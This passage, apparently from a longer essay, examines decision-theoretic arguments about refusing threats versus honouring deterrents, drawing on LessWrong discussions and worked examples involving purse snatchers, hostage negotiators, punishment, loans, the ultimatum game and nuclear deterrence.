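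Refusers may also benefit from the variety of agents a threatener could meet. DiGiovanni expects aggressive demands to be uncommon, because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. In another discussion of commitment races, a commenter argued that real agents seldom start out acting purely on calculated consequences. They tend to have inherited or learned defences against exploitation, and a bully who meets many of them will waste resources in fights and may unite them against him. Someone replied that people often do give in, citing governments that negotiate with terrorists. If so, blind threats would be worth making against anyone the threatener can't tell apart from those who give in. DiGiovanni also notes that an agent with unusual values might think the gains from exploiting others worth the risk of conflict. He still expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic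 conflict, but he doesn't think the usual arguments establish this.

Cooperation among targets would help more, as the four shopkeepers show. Targets share an interest in making threats unprofitable, and each refusal makes the next threat less attractive. Threateners share an interest too, since each fire makes the next racketeer more believable. Members of both groups are tempted to leave the burden to others. A shopkeeper would prefer that four of her neighbours refuse while she pays nothing and risks nothing, and a racketeer would prefer that a rival did the burning. Targets have an advantage because they gain from cooperating even if no threat is carried out, whereas racketeers sometimes have to set a fire to maintain their reputation. But targets have to agree before the racketeer has frightened too many of them, and they need a way to know that the others will hold out.

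More time to think might help them do this. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), accepts that two parties who commit to severe threats before looking at each other's commitments will both carry them out, but denies that anything forces them to commit in a hurry. On its account, one of the few real deadlines comes when an agent reads and verifies the other players' commitments, and until then the agent can think for as long as it likes. This would prevent commitments made out of panic or ignorance, but not the ones that concern DiGiovanni, in which each party has considered everything available to it, including the possibility that the other will stand firm, and still judges that the other is more likely to give way.

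## Deterrence and other demands the rule misjudges

A known refuser is safe from the mechanical blackmailer because she can get his money only if he hands it over. A purse snatcher can take a purse without the owner's cooperation, and the usual deterrent is the harm he expects. The owner therefore in effect demands that everyone she passes leave her purse alone or face a fight. If the snatcher follows the refusal test, he may have good reason to ignore her.

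### Purses, hostages and housework

A commenter in the 2011 LessWrong discussion raised this case against the proposed definition of extortion as an offer that the recipient would do best to have rejected in advance. A man wants what is in a woman's purse but fears that she will kick him, scratch him and call for help. He realises too late that he should have worn something frightening to show her that resisting would be useless. By the definition, she is extorting good behaviour from him. He is the target, what she demands is that he leave the purse alone, and the harm is the fight.

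Suppose the purse holds $200, and a fight would save it half the time but cost her $300 in injuries and him $600. If she predicted that he wouldn't be deterred, she would let the purse go, because fighting would save her only $100 on average and cost her $300. The fight is in B(pay) but not in B(refuse), so under either version of the test, he should take the purse.

If the purse holds $1,000, fighting gains her $500 on average, and she would resist anyone. He would expect 0.5 × $1,000 − $600 = −$100, so he should leave her alone. Few people think that a woman's right to defend her purse depends on how much cash is in it. Her temper also matters, because if she would fight out of anger, the harm occurs whichever response he forecasts, and he should leave even the $200 alone.

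An earlier comment in the same discussion put a hostage negotiator in the woman's place, and by the definition the negotiator is an extortionist. A man will kill his hostage unless someone pays $1 million into his offshore account and he gets safely beyond the reach of the law. The negotiator tells him that she will kill him if he kills the hostage and spare him if he lets the hostage go. He realizes too late that he should have hired a third party to do the killing, one with a professional reputation for following its original instructions whatever the client says afterwards.

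The test applies to his demand as well as hers. She should refuse to pay if he would not have taken a hostage had he predicted her refusal. If he predicts well, he then takes no hostage and she has nothing to deter. Her threat matters only if he has misjudged her or wants the hostage dead for some other reason, perhaps because the hostage is a witness. Whether he should heed it depends on what the police do with killers they have failed to deter. If they would storm the building to save other hostages, or routinely hunt down every killer, he should let the hostage go. If they would stop pursuing him once the hostage was dead, he should ignore her. Real police seldom stop pursuing a murderer, so the test usually gives the answer people want, though its reasoning doesn't consider the hostage's life.

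The housemate who will stop cleaning unless the man shares the work is a closer call. Suppose a clean house is worth 11 to her and 10 to him, and doing all the chores takes 8 in effort. Cleaning alone would leave her with 3 and a dirty house would leave her with 0, so if she knew he would never help, she would go on cleaning. Her strike is therefore not in B(refuse), and under the test he should refuse and keep his 10 instead of sharing the work and getting 6. If the chores took 12, cleaning alone would leave her at −1, and she would stop for her own sake. He should then share the work and get 4, since otherwise he gets nothing. She would also stop if the chores took 8 but the unfairness bothered her by more than 3, so in that case whether he should help depends on how much she resents doing all the work.

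### Punishment and repossession

Most people also think a thief should obey the criminal law. Suppose he stands to gain $1,000 from a theft, and a prison term would cost him the equivalent of $20,000 and the state $50,000. If prison had no effect except on his decision to steal, a state that predicted he would steal regardless would not pay to imprison him, so under the test he should steal.

Prison has other effects, though. If a thief would otherwise have committed sixty more thefts, jailing him prevents $60,000 of losses. It also frightens other thieves, which may be worth $50,000 even if it never deters this one. For either reason the state may jail a man it knew it couldn't deter, so under the rule he should obey the law. But frightening others is also why a racketeer burns down a shop whose owner will never pay, so by the same reasoning the shopkeeper should pay.

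Samin took a harder line when readers of his post on threats raised punishment. He thought it made sense to jail criminals or stop trading with them, but that a punishment that exists only to prevent an act won't work on smarter agents. One reader answered that the state has an interest in making examples of people, so a clever individual shouldn't ignore punishment, and that a cleverer population should be able to make it work at least as well as it does now. Samin replied that a society of smart people would overthrow a government that did something unfair instead of giving in to it.

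The disagreement depends partly on how many others reason this way. If all would-be thieves ignore examples, making examples is pointless, and imprisonment benefits the state only by keeping thieves off the street. If most thieves respond to examples, one who doesn't is like the dentist with frightened colleagues. He goes to prison, and his refusal doesn't change the practice.

*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), a short forum post, quotes Yudkowsky's related argument that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, because behaving like a rock is easy. Such an agent gains from being able to respond to offers of trade but not from being able to respond to threats. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The game in the title adds a third option, Nuke, which gives both players a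 payoff of −100 if either presses it. A player might threaten to press it unless the other cooperates while he defects, but he would have no reason to threaten a rock.

The post's writer objects that he would have the same reason as the racketeer, which is to stop his other victims from becoming rocks. Yudkowsky's principle already allowed for this by making an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of deciding. The exception is large, because it seems to cover a state that jails incorrigible thieves as an example to others.

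Debt looks like an easier case, but the original refusal test can still misjudge it. A landlord evicts a tenant who stops paying because he can let the home to someone else, and a bank usually recovers money by repossessing a house. Both would act for their own benefit even against someone they knew would refuse. But if the bank made its forecast before it lent, it would not have lent to a borrower it expected to default, and there would have been no house to repossess. The threat of repossession is therefore in B(pay) but not in B(refuse), so under the test the borrower should stop paying.

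The repaired test avoids this because it counts the loan she would have missed. Suppose the home is worth $250,000 to her and the repayments total $200,000. If the bank had correctly predicted that she would refuse to repay, she would not have got the home, which is worth more to her than the repayments, so she should pay. She should pay even if house prices have fallen so far that the bank would lose money by repossessing, provided the bank would have turned away anyone it expected to default in that situation.

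Taxes don't fit this pattern, because a state doesn't choose whom to serve by forecasting who will pay. A tax refuser can still use the roads, so the choice is mainly between the bill and the penalty. Samin called taxes somewhat threat-shaped but not clearly unfair, since people want everyone to pay for a government that works. One of his readers doubted that a citizen could gain by refusing some of the time, because the government has overwhelming power and everyone else gives in.

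### Turning down an unfair offer

In the ultimatum game, the responder turns down low offers to make them unprofitable. A LessWrong participant asked why Yudkowsky doesn't count this as a threat, in a discussion that began with a reading of his fiction on which you threaten someone if you purposely act against his preferences. Another participant illustrated "purposely" with an interstellar highway that destroys an inhabited planet. The builders threaten nobody if the planet is on the fastest route, but they threaten the inhabitants if they would have gone around the planet had the inhabitants not minded. The responder seems to be like the builders in the second case, since she gives up money only to penalise the proposer. The participant who gave the highway example called the question about the ultimatum game a good one and could not settle it.

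The refusal test can treat the proposer as the target of the responder's demand for $5. If she cares only about money and knows that he will never offer more than $1, she does better by accepting $1. Her rejection is therefore not in B(refuse), so he should offer $1. From her side, "$1 or nothing" is an ultimatum that he issues only because he expects her to accept, so she should reject it. If both follow the test, neither gets anything.

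The responder who accepts low offers at random escapes this, because she rejects a $1 offer just as often when she knows the proposer would never raise it. Her rejections are therefore in B(refuse), and the proposer does best to offer $5. But she does this by ignoring what he is going to do, as the Baron did when he bound himself to blackmail the Countess regardless of his forecast. The test does not account for the fact that she asks for half, or that a rejected proposer loses nothing he already had, whereas the Baron leaves the Countess worse off than before.

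### Refusing threats and making them

Yudkowsky's critics have noticed that he wants to refuse other people's threats but keep his own deterrents. *review planecrash*, a long review of the novel in which he set out much of this thinking, illustrates the problem with the Eisenhower administration's threat of massive nuclear retaliation if the Soviets took West Berlin. The reviewer asks what exact mathematics would have let the Americans call this deterrence rather than a threat if the Soviets strictly ignored threats. The reviewer's admittedly uninformed impression is that nobody has worked this out.

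The refusal test does give an answer, but it favours the Soviets. Nuclear war would have harmed the United States far more than losing West Berlin, so if the Americans had been sure that the Soviets would take the city regardless, they would have had no reason of their own to start one. By that test, the Soviets should have ignored the warning, unless they thought that the Americans would retaliate for the sake of other allies who were watching. Under the test, a threatened country should take account only of deterrents that their owner would be willing to use anyway, such as a garrison that would have fought for the city for its own sake.

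One reader of the review considered a moral distinction, on which a robber who threatens to blow up a bank makes a threat, while a bank with a policy of blowing up its own branches when robbers come has a deterrent. The reader rejected this because decision theory is meant to work for any preferences, including the robber's. The remaining suggestion was that the right word depends on whom it describes, as if "to make threats" were an irregular verb ("I make credible deterrence commitments, you escalate, they blackmail"). The reader thought this just as silly.

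In the novel, the hero, Keltham, tells the gods to reduce the amount of suffering in creation or he will destroy it. A commenter explains that this is not a threat in the relevant sense, because Keltham prefers destruction to the world as it is. The same demand from the god Nethys would have been a threat, because Nethys prefers the world to nothing. Under the refusal test, too, the other gods should yield to Keltham but refuse Nethys. People who rely on deterrence are usually in Nethys's position, since they would hate to carry out their threats.

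### Rights, proportion and fair shares

Participants in these discussions suggested three ways to exempt deterrents. One is to ask whether a demand takes something the target had a right to. Another is to exempt a proportionate response to someone else's threat. The third is to count a demand as a threat only if it would give the other party more than a fair share.

| Deterrent | Does it protect a right? | Is it a proportionate response to a threat? | Does it claim only a fair share? |
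|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting a purse snatcher | Yes | Only if snatching counts as a threat | Yes, if the purse isn't up for division |
| Killing a hostage taker who kills | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the hostage isn't up for division |
| Going on strike over chores | Yes, nobody owns her labour | No | Yes |
| Jailing a thief | Yes | Only if theft counts as a threat | Yes, if the goods aren't up for division |
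| Rejecting $4 out of $10 | Unclear, since nobody owns the $10 yet | Only if the offer counts as a threat | Yes, if half is fair |
| Nuclear war over West Berlin | Disputed | No | Disputed |

The commenter who told the purse story suggested the appeal to rights by comparing the woman with a child who throws tantrums in shops unless his parent buys him a toy. A parent known never to give in would face no tantrums, so the child fits the 2011 definition as well as the woman does. But the commenter called only the child an extortionist, because he makes trouble to get something he has no right to, while she makes trouble to keep what is hers.

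This is close to Nozick's moral baseline, and it needs a theory of who owns what. It also handles ordinary blackmail badly. A blackmailer often threatens only what she is legally entitled to do, such as sending a photograph to a newspaper, and commits an offence by asking for money not to do it. If only harms that violate a right count as threats, she makes no threat unless the target has a right to secrecy. If the test is instead whether she has a right to the money she demands, she fails it, but so does a shopkeeper before a customer has agreed to buy.

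The appeal to rights also gives the snatcher no reason to stop, because he does not care about the woman's rights. If she would give up her purse to a determined thief, he gains $200 by being determined, whoever owns the purse.

In a reply about the negotiator, one writer thought that proportion explains why people hesitate to call her an extortionist. She uses a matching threat to disarm an earlier one, and the writer thought people would see two extortionists if she had threatened the man's mother, his child or his whole village. The reply also described an escalation in which one person demands a dollar and threatens to punch the other on the nose if he doesn't get it. The other threatens his goldfish unless he backs down. They then take turns threatening a mother, a people and finally the universe, before the second person hands over the dollar.

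A cap on responses would stop this at the first step, but someone has to decide what matches a punch on the nose and who started the fight. Both sides in a long quarrel can usually name an earlier provocation, much as Armstrong's Americans and Soviets disagreed about the default in Cuba. The cap also doesn't explain why the aggressor should heed the threat of even a matching punch. Under the refusal test, he should ignore the threat if the other person would gain nothing by carrying it out. The exemption works only if aggressors adopt it, and adopting it leaves them with less.

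The fair-share repair most directly addresses *review planecrash*. A commenter there denied any tension, arguing that refusing threats means making sure the other party doesn't get more than a fair share by making them, and that the other party wants to do the same to you. On this view, the proposer who offers $4 is making a threat, and the responder who rejects it is defending her half. The striking housemate, like the responder, isn't making a threat.

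*review planecrash* presents the Shapley value, a formula for dividing what several people produce together, as a standard of fairness. It is the only method that leaves nothing undivided, gives equal contributors equal shares, gives nothing to anyone who adds nothing, and produces the same result whether two projects are divided separately or together. The commenter objected that a rational agent need not accept these four conditions, since someone with another idea of fairness can be consistent and no series of bets would guarantee her a loss. The reviewer replied that breaking the conditions was foolish only in the sense that it violated the common-sense requirements already laid down.

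The disagreement can change who counts as threatening whom. Suppose two people solve a puzzle for 12 chips, and the work costs one of them the equivalent of 3 chips and the other the equivalent of 1. An equal split gives each of them 6. Under the Shapley value, each first recovers the cost of the work and then takes half of the remaining 8, so the harder worker gets 7 and the other gets 5. Dividing in proportion to effort, as a child in the novel suggests, gives them 9 and 3. If the harder worker insists on 8 or nothing, she is making a threat by the first two standards but a modest request by the third.

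A formula for fair shares also has to start from what each party could get alone. If the woman alone has her $200 and the snatcher alone has nothing, the Shapley value gives her all of it. If we count the $200 as his because he could take it, he gets everything. To get the right answer, we have to decide beforehand that taking doesn't count, so we are again assuming the property right. Another reader of the review made a similar point about a silk merchant who meets a series of highwaymen, each of whom can burn the silk, as can the merchant. Splitting it evenly with each highwayman may seem fair, even though the merchant has only about 3% of his silk left after five of them.

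One of Samin's readers wanted to abandon incentives altogether because both rewards and threats are partly manipulative. He would instead ask whether the reasoning behind the other party's choice resembled a negotiation that respected him. This test also relies on a norm, which he said he couldn't state formally.

### A rule about incentives only

Defenders of the refusal test can reject all of these repairs and say that the test was never meant to match moral judgement. It tells a target how to serve its own aims, and some targets have bad aims. One reply in 2011 took this view of the negotiator, describing the conduct as textbook extortion, "albeit for a good cause". On this view the purse case is not a counterexample, because if a woman will give up her purse to anyone determined enough, a selfish thief does gain by being determined. A rule that implied otherwise would mislead him.

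The advice for her is then to make resistance something she would do anyway, by carrying an alarm she would lose nothing by setting off or living where the police pursue every theft. This position is consistent, and it means the test doesn't have to define ownership or fairness. But it makes the rule less attractive as a rule for everyone. If threats disappear once nobody responds to them, warnings that protect people would stop working too, unless the people who give them would carry them out for their own benefit.

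Incentives alone can still give some thieves a reason to back down. Suppose each successful purse snatching moves $200 from owner to thief and costs the owner another $50 to replace cards and keys. Someone who is the owner as often as the thief loses an average of $25 per snatching. If her choices are correlated with those of the people who rob her, as with the like-minded dentists, she does better to back down whenever an owner resists. This reason doesn't apply to a thief who never carries a purse.
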